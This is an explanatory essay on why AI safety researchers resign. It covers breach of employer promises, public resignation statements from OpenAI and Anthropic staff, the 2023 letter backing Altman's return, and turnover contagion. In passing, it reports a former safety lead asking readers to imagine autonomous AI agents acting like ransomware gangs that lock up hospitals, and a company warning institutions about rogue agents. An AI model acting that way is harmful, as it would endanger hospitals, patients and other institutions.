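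This could mean people can tolerate an employer's failings as long as they can still do useful work themselves. If so, an AI company might lose more safety researchers by refusing them computing power than by rewriting its mission statement. The finding needs to be replicated, since only 2% of the graduates invited took part and feeling thwarted explained only a small part of the difference between those who left and those who stayed.

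Deng and colleagues found that the Chinese hospital staff made slightly more extra effort for patients, while Nielsen and colleagues found that the American graduates put in less effort for their employer. These results may be compatible, since a disappointed employee could do more for the cause and less for the company.

Nielsen and colleagues also found that feeling thwarted damaged employees' view of their employer more when they had frequent contact with the people their work was meant to help. AI safety researchers rarely meet the people they hope to protect, so they might react less strongly than a nurse who sees her patients every day. But they may have thought about those people for most of their careers, which could make up for the lack of contact.

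### Why people who want to leave often stay

Broken promises are more closely linked to plans to leave than to actual departures, partly because of how researchers measure them. In most studies, employees report broken promises and plans to leave at the same time, so a bad mood can affect both answers. That mood has less effect on whether they leave months later.

The small number of people who leave in any given year also limits how strongly breach can correlate with leaving. Suppose that 14.5% of a workforce left, as in the American sample, and that they were the 14.5% with the strongest sense of breach. If breach scores followed a bell curve, the correlation would be only about 0.65, even though breach predicted every departure. In reality some contented people also leave, perhaps because a partner has found work in another city, and this weakens the correlation further.

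The remaining difference reflects real obstacles, since a person who wants to go may need another job first, and may have shares or a work visa that depend on staying. Jayaweera and colleagues found that in countries with higher unemployment, breach was more closely tied to wanting to leave, but not clearly more or less tied to actually leaving. This could be because people in a weak job market look for other jobs but can't find them, though six studies of departures are too few to settle it.

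AI researchers have many other employers to choose from, so they may be more likely than most workers to leave when they want to. But people who joined for a cause also have an unusual reason to stay, because resigning gives up their influence over it. Brundage told colleagues in his farewell message that leaving OpenAI had been hard partly because work there could have such a large effect, "now more than ever".

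### Five people who explained why they left

Public resignation statements are a rough test of the theory. Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team, posted his on social media in May 2024. Brundage, by then OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for AGI, published his that October. In February 2026 the economist Zoë Hitzig announced in a *New York Times* essay that she had left OpenAI, where she had helped shape how it built and priced its models. Mrinank Sharma, who led a research team on safeguards at Anthropic, posted his farewell letter the same week. David Robinson, who had led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, explained his resignation in *The Atlantic* in October 2026, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

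| Who left | What they had been promised or had expected | What they said had gone wrong | Whom or what they blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | The best place in the world to study how to control very capable AI | Products came before safety, and his team struggled to get computing power | OpenAI's leaders and their priorities |
| Miles Brundage, OpenAI | A nonprofit, and later a company with strong safeguards for its mission | Limits on what he could publish had become too much | No individual; he warned that private and public interests can diverge |
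| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI | A chance to help the company anticipate the problems AI would cause | OpenAI was testing advertisements in ChatGPT and no longer seemed interested in those problems | A business model that could exploit what users confide |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | A chance to contribute to AI safety, which he said he had been given | People faced constant pressure to set aside what mattered most | Himself, the company and society |
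| David Robinson, OpenAI | No specific promise in the news report of his essay | The rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care | OpenAI's culture, and an industry habit of fixing problems only once they appear |

Leike came closest to alleging a broken promise. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and complained about computing power, but he did not mention the 20% that OpenAI had promised his team. Most of what these five people described is closer to a cause gradually losing priority than to a company breaking a particular commitment. That makes their complaints harder for a company to disprove and for anyone else to check.

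Hitzig's case fits Morrison and Robinson's standard model least well. The model starts with a promise that someone has already failed to keep, whereas Hitzig left partly because she expected OpenAI to break one later. She did not think advertising was wrong in itself, and she expected OpenAI to follow its own rules for advertisements at first. But she feared that the income would give it a strong reason to relax them later, when it held an enormous record of people's medical worries, relationships and beliefs.

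As Thompson and Bunderson would predict, most of the complaints were about harm to other people. Hitzig worried about ChatGPT's users, and Robinson asked readers to imagine autonomous AI agents behaving like ransomware gangs and locking up hospitals. Brundage is a partial exception because the publishing limits affected him directly, but he wanted to publish to influence AI policy. His complaint and Leike's about chips both closely match the thwarted impact that predicted departures in the American survey.

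Several people who resigned had also tried to change things first. Leike said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for quite some time. Brundage wrote that he had already told executives and the board a fair amount about what the company needed to do. A commentator quoted by Obsolete inferred that the executives and board had not been listening, though Brundage did not say so. Sharma was proud of his work on ways to help Anthropic live up to its values. These accounts fit the idea that people fight for a cause before they leave, but almost anyone explaining a resignation would want to say they had tried.

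Departing staff showed less sign of feeling betrayed than the theory might suggest. Leike openly criticized OpenAI but also urged its remaining staff to change its culture. Brundage called the company an exciting place to work and told colleagues that they had an obligation to speak up, which he thought usually had milder consequences than people feared. *Obsolete* suggested that such warmth may be tactical, since someone who believes that careful employees can still influence OpenAI would not want to frighten them away. Outsiders cannot confirm this, but it is a reason not to take a friendly farewell as proof that the person was content.

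Robinson left after OpenAI had taken several costly precautions. Besides abandoning the Astra release, it had recently stopped training its most advanced models and warned more than 100 institutions about rogue agents, The News International reported. He argued that new rules would not be enough and that AI companies needed layers of backup protection, as nuclear plants and busy airports have. He told NPR that the "culture is broken" at OpenAI (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). A few cautious decisions may do little to restore an employee's trust once he blames the culture, though Robinson may have decided to leave before OpenAI made them.

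### The companies' replies and what the statements leave out

The companies mostly answered by describing their safeguards, as Altman and Brockman did after Leike resigned. After Robinson's essay, OpenAI said it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Before it began testing advertisements, it had published principles stating that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it would keep conversations private from advertisers. Those principles address the advertisements Hitzig saw at launch, but not her prediction that OpenAI would weaken its rules.

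Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for Sharma's work, and pointed out that he was neither its head of safety nor in charge of its wider safeguards. This fairly corrected some of the more dramatic coverage but did not address what he had written about pressure inside the company. Brundage's departure produced the least public disagreement. He said OpenAI had offered to support his independent research.

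These five people chose to explain themselves in public, so they can't represent everyone who left. Someone who leaves for a much higher salary at a competitor, for example, has little reason to write about it. The group also excludes people who saw the same events and stayed, and without them it is impossible to tell whether feeling that a promise was broken made anyone more likely to leave. Some former employees may also have kept quiet because of exit agreements like the one Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign at OpenAI.

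The statements also had purposes beyond explaining a decision to leave. Leike wanted to change the company he was leaving, Brundage was starting a career in independent policy work, and Robinson was arguing for a different approach to safety across the industry. Pay and rival offers hardly appear in the statements. Leike did not mention another job in his, although he joined Anthropic later the same month. The stated reasons could still be true, since a person can be angry about a mission and also have a good offer.

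Comments made before a resignation are more useful than later ones, because the person is not yet justifying a decision to leave. Brundage's remarks from 2019 show that OpenAI's nonprofit status mattered to him when he joined, but they do not show why he left. When he resigned in 2024, OpenAI was reportedly planning to restructure its business as a public benefit corporation. Obsolete suspected a connection, but Brundage gave other reasons.

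## Why nearly all OpenAI staff backed the dismissed chief executive in 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on a Friday in November 2023. By the end of Monday, 747 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned, and late on Tuesday the board agreed to take him back. Some signatories have since testified that they signed for reasons other than support for Altman.

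### Five days in November

The board announced on November 17 that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that it had lost confidence in him, Fortune (2023) reported. The board gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The directors also removed Greg Brockman as chairman and expected him to stay at the company, but he quit within hours. Three senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Madry and Szymon Sidor, quit the same day, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*.

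Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four remaining directors, took questions at a hastily called staff meeting. Victor, Palazzolo and colleagues, working from a transcript, reported that at least two employees asked him whether the dismissal was a "coup" or a "hostile takeover". Employees had already been arguing about whether OpenAI was developing AI safely enough, so some of them probably saw the dismissal as part of that argument.

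Altman's allies spent the weekend trying to get him back. According to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*, they included OpenAI's investors and Satya Nadella, chief executive of OpenAI's largest backer, Microsoft. On Sunday night Murati told a director she planned to bring back Altman and Brockman. The directors instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch who had long favored a cautious approach to AI. Shear promised to hire an independent investigator to look into the dismissal.

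Just before midnight Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new AI laboratory at Microsoft. He had been preparing for this since Saturday, when Microsoft's lawyers drew up papers for a new company. Nadella later explained at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit that OpenAI's employees were planning to quit in large numbers, and he did not want them to start a separate company or scatter to competitors (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*).

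In a letter released on Monday, staff wrote that the directors "lack competence, judgment and care for our mission and employees". The signers said they might move to Microsoft, which had assured them of jobs for everyone, unless the whole board resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Sutskever signed too, and wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. The other three directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, held out. They were prepared to test whether employees would quit, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*.

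Talks continued on Tuesday, and late that night OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. The new directors were Bret Taylor, a technology executive whom the staff letter had suggested, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back at that point.

### From 505 signatures to 747

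The journalist Kara Swisher posted the letter on Monday morning and reported that 505 of 700 employees had signed it. At 10:45 a.m. Eastern time (7:45 a.m. in San Francisco), Fortune (2023) also reported more than 500 signatures out of 700. This was less than eight hours after Microsoft's announcement. Since the letter mentioned Microsoft's new laboratory, most of the signers had probably signed it overnight.

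The number of signatories kept rising during the day. Silicon Republic noted that the published copy carried 599 names when about 700 people had signed. By mid-afternoon more than 95% of staff had signed, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. The Irish Times, citing people with direct knowledge of the matter, gave the highest figure, 747 out of 770 by the end of Monday. Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) still gave a lower figure of at least 725 on Tuesday, which was probably out of date.

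Early reports put OpenAI's workforce at 700 and later ones at 770, so the early percentages of staff who signed look too high. The 505 signatures were 72% of 700 employees but 66% of 770, and the final 747 were 97% of 770. The 23 people who did not sign may have supported the board, but some could have been ill, on leave or unwilling to sign any petition.

Signing the letter was also a much smaller commitment than resigning. According to *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*, a *WIRED* report, employees wrote only that they might quit. Someone who had no intention of working for Microsoft could therefore sign and keep working at OpenAI.

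### How a few people can set off hundreds

The sociologist Mark Granovetter offered one way to understand a surge like this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In his model, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before that person joins in. Someone with a threshold of 0 will act without waiting for anyone else.

Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Their thresholds, the number of rioters each must see before joining, are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins in, which brings in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 people are rioting.

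If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody else would join a single rioter, so the riot would end there. The average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51, but the number of rioters would fall from 100 to one.

In general, if *n* people have acted so far, the total after the next round is the number of people whose threshold is *n* or lower. The process stops when that total stops growing. In the first square, *n* + 1 people always have a threshold of *n* or lower, so one more person joins each round until everyone has joined. In the second, only one person has a threshold of 1 or lower, so the process stops at one.

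At OpenAI, Brockman and the three researchers resigned first, before Microsoft had publicly offered them jobs. Executives' signatures probably made signing feel safer for junior staff, and Microsoft's promise of jobs lowered the risk for everyone. If the model is right, far fewer employees could have signed with almost the same opinions among staff, for example if Nadella had waited until Wednesday to make his offer.

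Nobody measured employees' thresholds, though, so the model is only one possible explanation. Five hundred people could also have signed overnight if each had been angry enough to sign alone.

Unlike people who stay out of a riot and can go home, employees who refused to sign the letter might have found themselves at a company that most of their colleagues had left. Each new signature made that more likely. Once 500 people had signed, a researcher could have had a good reason to join them even if she didn't care what they thought of her. The last 200 signatures are therefore weaker evidence of support for Altman than the first few.

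### Signing without agreeing

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for when people publicly express a view they do not hold, usually because of social pressure. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he used it to help explain why the communist governments of Eastern Europe seemed secure until they fell in 1989. Many citizens had hidden their opposition and revealed it only when enough other people did. After the governments fell, some of their former supporters had reason to pretend they had always opposed them.

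A signature count cannot measure agreement. Imagine two companies with 770 employees each. At the first, 747 people want their chief executive back, and each would sign a letter even if nobody else did. At the second, only 300 people want him back. Another 447 do not, but will sign once they see 300 names, and 23 will never sign. Both letters get 747 signatures, although only 39% of the second company's staff want him back. If one of those 300 supporters had been on vacation, the second letter would have stopped at 299 signatures.

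OpenAI's employees had some reason to hide their doubts. A published copy of the letter listed hundreds of names. Many employees posted the message "OpenAI is nothing without its people", and Altman answered several of them with heart emojis, the *South China Morning Post* reported. A colleague who posted nothing might have stood out. Staff also pressed Sutskever over the weekend to change sides, according to *The Irish Times*. In December 2023, *Business Insider* reported that some employees had felt pressured to sign and that few had really wanted to work for Microsoft.

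However, a person could sign the letter sincerely without endorsing Altman. Rosie Campbell, the former member of the AGI Readiness team, signed it. According to *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, she testified in 2026 that she had feared employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. She thought Altman's return was the best way to stop OpenAI from disintegrating. If so, she sincerely preferred his return to the alternative, but her signature could not show how she felt about either outcome.

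By April 2025, Campbell was one of 12 former OpenAI employees who had made a court filing in Musk's case against the company (Fortune, 2025). That would be hard to explain if she had been an Altman loyalist in 2023.

Sutskever's signature is even harder to read as an endorsement. He had written a memo to the directors about Altman's conduct, and in an October 2025 deposition he confirmed that he had thought dismissal was the right response (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). He told the court in 2026 why he later supported Altman's return: "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed" (Hemmadi (2026), in *Sutskever’s concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*). Observer reported that he called the reversal a "Hail Mary". His testimony suggests that he had mainly changed his mind about what dismissing Altman would do to OpenAI, although his public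 expression of regret in 2023 could easily have been taken as a change of mind about Altman himself.

Murati also signed, although she later testified that Altman had sometimes been deceptive with her (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026)).

These witnesses were explaining, more than two years later, why they had supported a man they later criticized, and fear of a collapse is a more comfortable reason to give than peer pressure or money. But Sutskever's account is more believable because his earlier memo records his low opinion of Altman before anyone threatened to leave. Three people's accounts cannot show how many of the other 744 felt the same way.

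### Loyalty, anger, money and fear

Trust in Altman best explains why some people acted first. Brockman and the three researchers resigned before most of their colleagues had taken sides. They may have expected Altman to start another company and hire them, but wanting to follow him there would show confidence in him. The letter's demand for his return also suggests trust, since people who only disliked the directors did not need to ask for it.

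Many employees were probably also angry at how the board had acted. The signers complained about how the directors had removed Altman and Brockman, and said the dismissal had come as a surprise. Morrison and Robinson's model of broken promises would predict such anger at an unexplained decision. Sutskever badly misjudged the reaction, testifying that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way", according to Calcalist.

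Employees went ahead with the letter even though Shear had promised an investigation. This is some evidence that they wanted more than a fair process, but an investigation would have taken weeks, and on Monday morning they still had no explanation for the dismissal.

Employees also had a great deal of money at stake. OpenAI was in the middle of a tender offer, which lets staff of a private company sell shares to investors. The offer, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, valued OpenAI at $86 billion. *OpenAI's venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* (Mathews, 2023) reports that a similar sale in April had valued the company at $29 billion. If the number of shares had not changed much, a stake worth $100,000 in April would have been worth nearly $300,000 at the new price.

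The sale was due to close in early December, but the buyers had not yet sent the money. Shontell (2023) wrote in *The OpenAI saga is far from over* that the deal was "as good as dead" without Altman. Some investors were considering writing down their OpenAI holdings to zero, apparently to pressure the board. The sale went ahead after Altman returned, and the *New York Times* reported in February 2024 that it had valued OpenAI at $80 billion or more.

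The financial motive is strong, but Microsoft might have compensated employees for shares they left behind. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, estimated in text messages with Altman and Nadella that this would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested shares (Heath, in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*). Staff who expected such a payment would have had less reason to worry about the tender offer. It is unclear how many of them knew about the idea, and Lightcap's estimate was not a promise to pay.

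Some people at OpenAI have also acted against their financial interests. Sutskever owned about $4 billion of shares when he voted to dismiss Altman, and said in his deposition that he had not been worried about losing them. Todor Markov, another of the 12 former employees behind the 2025 court filing, told Fortune that much of his life savings was in OpenAI shares and that he could lose a lot if Musk won. These two may be unusual, but their actions are a reason not to assume that every employee with shares signed the letter to protect their money.

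Employees also faced pressure from people other than their colleagues. Shontell understood that one of OpenAI's venture capital investors had helped draft the letter. According to The Mendocino Voice, McCauley testified that the directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to tell them, "There's been an evil coup". If the reports were accurate, many employees heard Altman's explanation before the board gave them its own.

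Fear that OpenAI would collapse is the motive with the best direct evidence, because Campbell, Sutskever and Murati all described it under oath. It also fits with the other explanations, since employees could fear a collapse because it would end the tender offer, give the work to Microsoft, or separate them from colleagues they liked.

Each of these motives would lead a person to sign the same letter, so the number of signatures does not show why people signed. The order in which they signed might help. If money mattered most, people with large shareholdings should have signed earlier than recent recruits in similar jobs. If peer pressure mattered most, people should have signed soon after their closest teammates. OpenAI may have the records to check this, but nobody has published such an analysis. Most likely, a loyal and angry group started the letter, and many of the others signed because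 they feared being left at a failing company.

### What the directors say they were doing

The directors said they had lost trust in Altman over time. According to Ortutay and O'Brien, Toner testified that no single event had caused the dismissal and that the directors had spoken of "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight.

McCauley agreed under questioning that six issues had contributed to the dismissal, according to Heath. Three concerned OpenAI's internal safety board, including the fact that it had not reviewed GPT-4 before the model was tested in India, and Altman's alleged false claim that it had approved three additions to the model. McCauley also said that Altman had not told the directors about ChatGPT before its release and had falsely claimed she wanted Toner off OpenAI's board. The sixth issue was that the directors had spent months failing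 to agree on a new member with expertise in AI safety. Toner said Altman had contributed to that deadlock and had generally proposed people with a background in commercial startups.

Altman denies the central charge, testifying that "I was not trying to deceive the board," and said he felt bad about the misunderstandings (California Insider). WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that Taylor, who now chairs OpenAI's board, told the court Altman had been forthright with him.

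The jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI found that he had sued too late, and it did not rule on the merits of his complaint (Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal, and in March 2024 published a summary of the firm's findings but not the full report. The firm concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from worries about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the directors had the authority to dismiss Altman but that his conduct did not require them to.

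By that account, the conflict was over trust, although several of the alleged falsehoods were about safety reviews. A board cannot enforce a safety commitment if it relies on its chief executive to say whether a model has passed a review and does not believe him.

Secrecy helps explain why employees knew so little. Sutskever sent his 52-page memo only to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, in a disappearing email. He did not show it to Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions about removing him, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". Such fears gave the directors a reason not to warn employees, investors or Microsoft before the announcement. Murati had supplied most or all of the memo's screenshots, so publishing the evidence on Friday, when the directors put her in charge, could also have exposed her as a source.

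### The case for the staff

Sutskever himself gave some of the best arguments against what the board did. He testified that the directors had rushed because of inexperience, and he added at the trial that they had received poor legal advice. Parts of his memo relied on things Murati had told him about other executives, which he did not check with the people involved. He believed Altman had misrepresented a lawyer's opinion about the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4, but he never spoke to the lawyer. Two years later he still did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He said the experience had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

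The memo may still have been right, since Murati later gave her own sworn account of the dispute over the review, which supported the accusation. But the directors dismissed a chief executive partly on evidence that the memo's compiler had not verified, and WilmerHale noted that they had not given Altman a chance to respond. Employees who thought the board had acted carelessly were largely right, though they could not have known most of these details.

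The directors' conduct after the dismissal gave employees more cause for concern. OpenAI had two interim chief executives in three days. Nadella, whose company supplied OpenAI's computing power, testified that he never got a clear explanation of what Altman had done. Sutskever also described a call that weekend with Anthropic's founders about a possible merger. He strongly opposed the merger and said other directors, particularly Toner, were much more supportive, according to Calcalist. The talks soon ended because of practical obstacles.

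OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. She had a point in principle, because OpenAI's nonprofit existed to benefit humanity, and closing a sufficiently dangerous company could do that. Sutskever accepted this for extreme circumstances but said that in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no. To employees who heard about the remark, it must have sounded as if a director was willing to sacrifice their work without telling them why.

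Campbell's reason for signing is probably the best defense of the letter on safety grounds. If OpenAI had collapsed and most of its researchers had moved to Microsoft together, they would have continued the research at a company with no nonprofit board above it and no published duty to put the mission first. Anyone who valued those protections could reasonably prefer to keep them, even with Altman in charge.

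The letter's demand that Altman return before anyone had investigated him is harder to justify. Employees had seen almost none of the evidence, so they could judge the board's process but not his honesty. They could have asked for a full explanation, new directors and a quick inquiry while someone else ran the company. But Microsoft's offer was already public and competitors were recruiting OpenAI's staff, so the company might not have survived waiting several weeks.

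### What the threat did to the board's power

Formally, the directors held all the power. Mathews reported that investors who had bought shares in April had no control over the company. McCauley said she had understood OpenAI's structure as a way to resist pressure from investors, but nothing in it was designed to resist pressure from employees. Many employees owned shares, which gave them much the same financial interest in Altman's return as the investors had. The staff letter therefore gave investors a way to influence the board that their contracts had not.

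Microsoft's offer made it easier for employees to leave and increased the harm to OpenAI if they did, the two factors that matter in Clark, Golder and Golder's model. Employees could move together instead of each looking for a new job. Toner testified that the offer "significantly increased the credibility" of their threats to leave and gave Altman more leverage.

The offer also meant that if the directors refused to reinstate Altman, much of the workforce could continue the same research at Microsoft while the nonprofit controlled a nearly empty company. The directors therefore risked losing any influence over the technology they were supposed to oversee. Without the offer, employees might have scattered, and a director who thought OpenAI was moving too fast could have accepted the resulting delay. Toner said the offer "changed the calculus for us about what the best way" to pursue the mission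 was.

The directors who had dismissed Altman still had bargaining power, because he could not return without their agreement. One of them kept his seat, Altman stayed off the board for the time being, and the new board commissioned an investigation. But Microsoft had a say in who joined the board. According to WIRED, Nadella and his colleagues discussed 14 possible directors and objected to at least two. Nadella described this as making suggestions. Luciano-Adams reported that he had mostly proposed general business leaders because he "didn't think the challenge was safety".

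Throughout those five days, the directors kept their legal right to dismiss the chief executive, but they lost the ability to make a dismissal last without the consent of the people who built the models. Before announcing a dismissal, a future board would need to give employees a convincing explanation and have a successor they would work for. Even then, the dismissal might not last if a rich competitor offered to hire everyone.

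Nobody knows how many of the 747 employees who threatened to move to Microsoft would have done so. The directors gave in before finding out, so even employees who were bluffing helped bring Altman back.

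## How one departure leads to others

The mass exit that OpenAI's staff threatened in November 2023 never happened, but over the following year the company lost many of the people who worked on the long-term risks of AI, mostly one or two at a time. Each resignation may have made the next more likely, since colleagues could take it as a sign that leaving was possible and perhaps wise. But the people who left had all seen the same company decisions, so they might have left at about the same time without influencing one another.

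### Why contented people quit

Osiwalska (2026) summarizes the older theories of quitting, in which an employee grows less satisfied, looks for other jobs and eventually leaves. Lee and Mitchell (1994), in *An Alternative Approach*, proposed an "unfolding model" in which a person can be content with a job until a jarring event, called a shock, makes them reconsider it. A shock can be good news, such as an unexpected job offer, and it can come from outside work, such as a pregnancy. The person then asks whether the job still fits their principles, goals and plans for reaching those goals.

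Lee and Mitchell described four routes out of a job. A revised version from 1999 has five:

| Route | What starts it | What the person does next |
|---|---|---|
| Planned exit | A shock that sets off a plan the person already had | Leaves quickly without looking for another job, however satisfied they were |
| Abrupt exit | A shock that clashes with the person's values, goals or plans | Leaves without looking for another job |
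| Shock and search | A shock that causes such a clash and makes the job unsatisfying | Looks around and leaves with an offer in hand or very likely |
| Slow exit without a search | A clash that develops gradually | Grows dissatisfied and leaves without looking |
| Slow exit with a search | A clash that develops gradually | Grows dissatisfied, looks around and leaves with an offer in hand or very likely |

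A safety researcher who had privately decided to resign if her company dropped a particular promise would be making a planned exit. A plan to leave can also come from colleagues. In *Mapping the decision to quit*, a survey of nurses who had left British hospitals, Morrell, Loan-Clarke and colleagues counted being influenced by a colleague's departure as one sign of a ready-made plan.

The model's record is mixed. Its creators could assign 212 of 229 American accountants to one of the five routes, but Morrell and colleagues could not place 81 of their 352 nurses. Many of these nurses had left for personal reasons that the questionnaire did not capture, including one who had thoroughly enjoyed the job but wanted to live near the sea again.

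British nurses could easily find other work, and 339 of the 352 had an offer or expected one when they left. AI researchers can also find other work easily, so most will have or expect another offer when they resign, whatever made them want to leave. A quick move to a competitor is therefore weak evidence that the competitor's offer was the reason.

Shocks seem to be common. Holtom and Inderrieden (2006) cite a study of several industries in which a shock, rather than accumulated dissatisfaction, immediately preceded more than 60% of voluntary departures. About 44% of the nurses reported one. These figures are less informative than they seem because an event counts as a shock only if it makes someone think about leaving. A researcher would also need to know how many people went through the same event and stayed. In *Shocks and final straws*, Kulik, Treuren and Bordia used exit interviews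 and found that people on the same route could have had very different shocks, some at work and some at home.

Two well-known departures from OpenAI fit more than one route. Jan Leike wrote that his long-running disagreement with the company's leaders had "reached a breaking point", as Goldman reported. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had started to think about leaving before the board dismissed Sam Altman. He said the crisis "sealed the deal", but he stayed for about five more months. In both cases, disaffection built slowly until a particular moment settled the decision to leave. A survey that asked Kokotajlo whether a single event had made him think about leaving could easily have missed either his gradual disaffection or the effect of the crisis.

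### When colleagues start looking for jobs

Turnover contagion occurs when colleagues' leaving or job hunting makes a person more likely to leave. Felps, Mitchell and colleagues ran the best-known test of it in *Turnover Contagion* (2009). They reasoned that changing jobs is risky and uncertain, so people look to their coworkers when deciding whether to consider it. Someone who hears a colleague mention an interview may start to think of leaving as a realistic option.

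Felps and colleagues first surveyed 8,663 employees in 1,037 departments of an American company that ran golf courses, clubs and resorts. They measured each employee's job embeddedness, which covers how well people fit their work and their town, how many ties they have to others, and what they would give up by leaving. Over the next 18 months, 2,001 of these employees quit. Employees were more likely to quit if their coworkers were less embedded, even after the researchers accounted for the employees' own embeddedness, satisfaction, commitment, age and length of service.

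The second study covered 234 employees at 45 branches of a bank in the American Midwest, 60 of whom quit within two years. This time the survey also asked whether people had revised a résumé, gone to an interview or talked to coworkers about getting a new job. Branches with less embedded staff had more job hunting, and employees in branches with more job hunting were more likely to quit. Once the researchers accounted for coworkers' job hunting, coworkers' embeddedness was no longer clearly linked to quitting. This is consistent with people reacting to their colleagues' job hunting.

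Felps and colleagues calculated that when coworkers were one standard deviation more embedded, a fairly typical difference, a person's yearly chance of quitting fell from 15.4% to 8.5% at the leisure company and from 12.9% to 4.2% at the bank. The coefficients in their tables imply smaller effects. The leisure company's coefficient is −0.19, which on the usual reading multiplies the odds of quitting by 0.83 and would lower 15.4% only to about 13%. The bank's coefficients would lower 12.9% to between 5.6% and 7%, which is still a large effect but comes from a small sample.

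The studies' results could also have another explanation, such as a bad branch manager who made each employee want to look for work, regardless of what coworkers did. Felps and colleagues did not record what anyone saw or heard coworkers do, and they did not account for the quality of managers or for pay policy. They did account for coworkers' average satisfaction and commitment, neither of which had a clear link with quitting, and this makes the bad-manager explanation somewhat less likely.

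Departures can also make the people who remain more committed. David Krackhardt and Lyman Porter studied fast-food restaurants in the 1980s and found that quitting tended to spread among employees with similar positions in the network of who talked to whom. But employees who had been close to the leavers and stayed became more satisfied and committed. Perhaps the leavers had been the ones complaining, or those who stayed needed to justify their choice. A run of resignations at an AI company could similarly leave a smaller team that is happier with its leaders.

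### Following a leader out

A leader's departure can prompt more resignations than a peer's. Leaders usually know more about what executives are planning, so their staff may treat a leader's resignation as evidence about the company's direction. The staff also lose the person who argued for their budget. A leader who starts or joins another company may also offer them jobs there.

Gary Ballinger, David Lehman and David Schoorman found in 2010 that employees who got on well with their boss were less likely to quit, but only until the boss left. A team that stayed together because of a popular leader may therefore be especially likely to lose members after that leader leaves.

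Departing leaders have their own reasons to take colleagues with them. Boris Groysberg, Linda-Eling Lee and Ashish Nanda followed more than 1,000 star stock analysts at investment banks and reported in 2008 that those who changed employers performed worse afterward, especially if they moved alone. Much of their apparent individual talent had depended on their colleagues. An AI researcher whose results depend on a few trusted engineers would have a similar reason to recruit them.

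The clearest example at OpenAI is from 2023, when three senior researchers quit on the day the board dismissed Altman. In May 2024, Leike announced his resignation immediately after his co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, announced his own, Fortune (2024) reported. Sutskever's exit may have affected the timing of Leike's departure more than his decision to leave, since Leike had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders long before then and the two men went to different companies.

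Research on departures across whole teams or organizations puts more weight on working conditions. Angela Heavey, Jacob Holwerda and John Hausknecht pooled 82 studies in 2013. Among the causes they examined, they found the strongest and most consistent results for employers' investment in staff, such as pay and benefits, and for signs of how rooted people were in their jobs. Coworkers share many of these conditions, so a wave of departures can occur without one departure leading to another.

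A second analysis from 2013, by Tae-Youn Park and Jason Shaw, found that organizations with more voluntary turnover performed worse, with a correlation of −0.15. This correlation accounts for only about 2% of the variation in performance, and some of it may arise because people leave organizations that are already struggling. Averages across whole companies are also a poor guide to what happens in a small safety team whose members may be almost impossible to replace.

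### The departures from OpenAI in 2024

The losses among OpenAI's safety and policy staff came in roughly this order:

- **April:** Kokotajlo resigns. OpenAI reportedly fires Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, for leaking information.
- **May 14:** Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, resigns. Sutskever and Leike announce their departures later that day.
- **By late August:** The co-founder John Schulman has left, as have Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Todor Markov, Jonathan Uesato and Jeffrey Wu.
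- **September:** Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, leaves with two research leaders.
- **October:** Miles Brundage resigns, and OpenAI closes the AGI Readiness team that he led.
- **End of the year:** Rosie Campbell, a member of that team, leaves.

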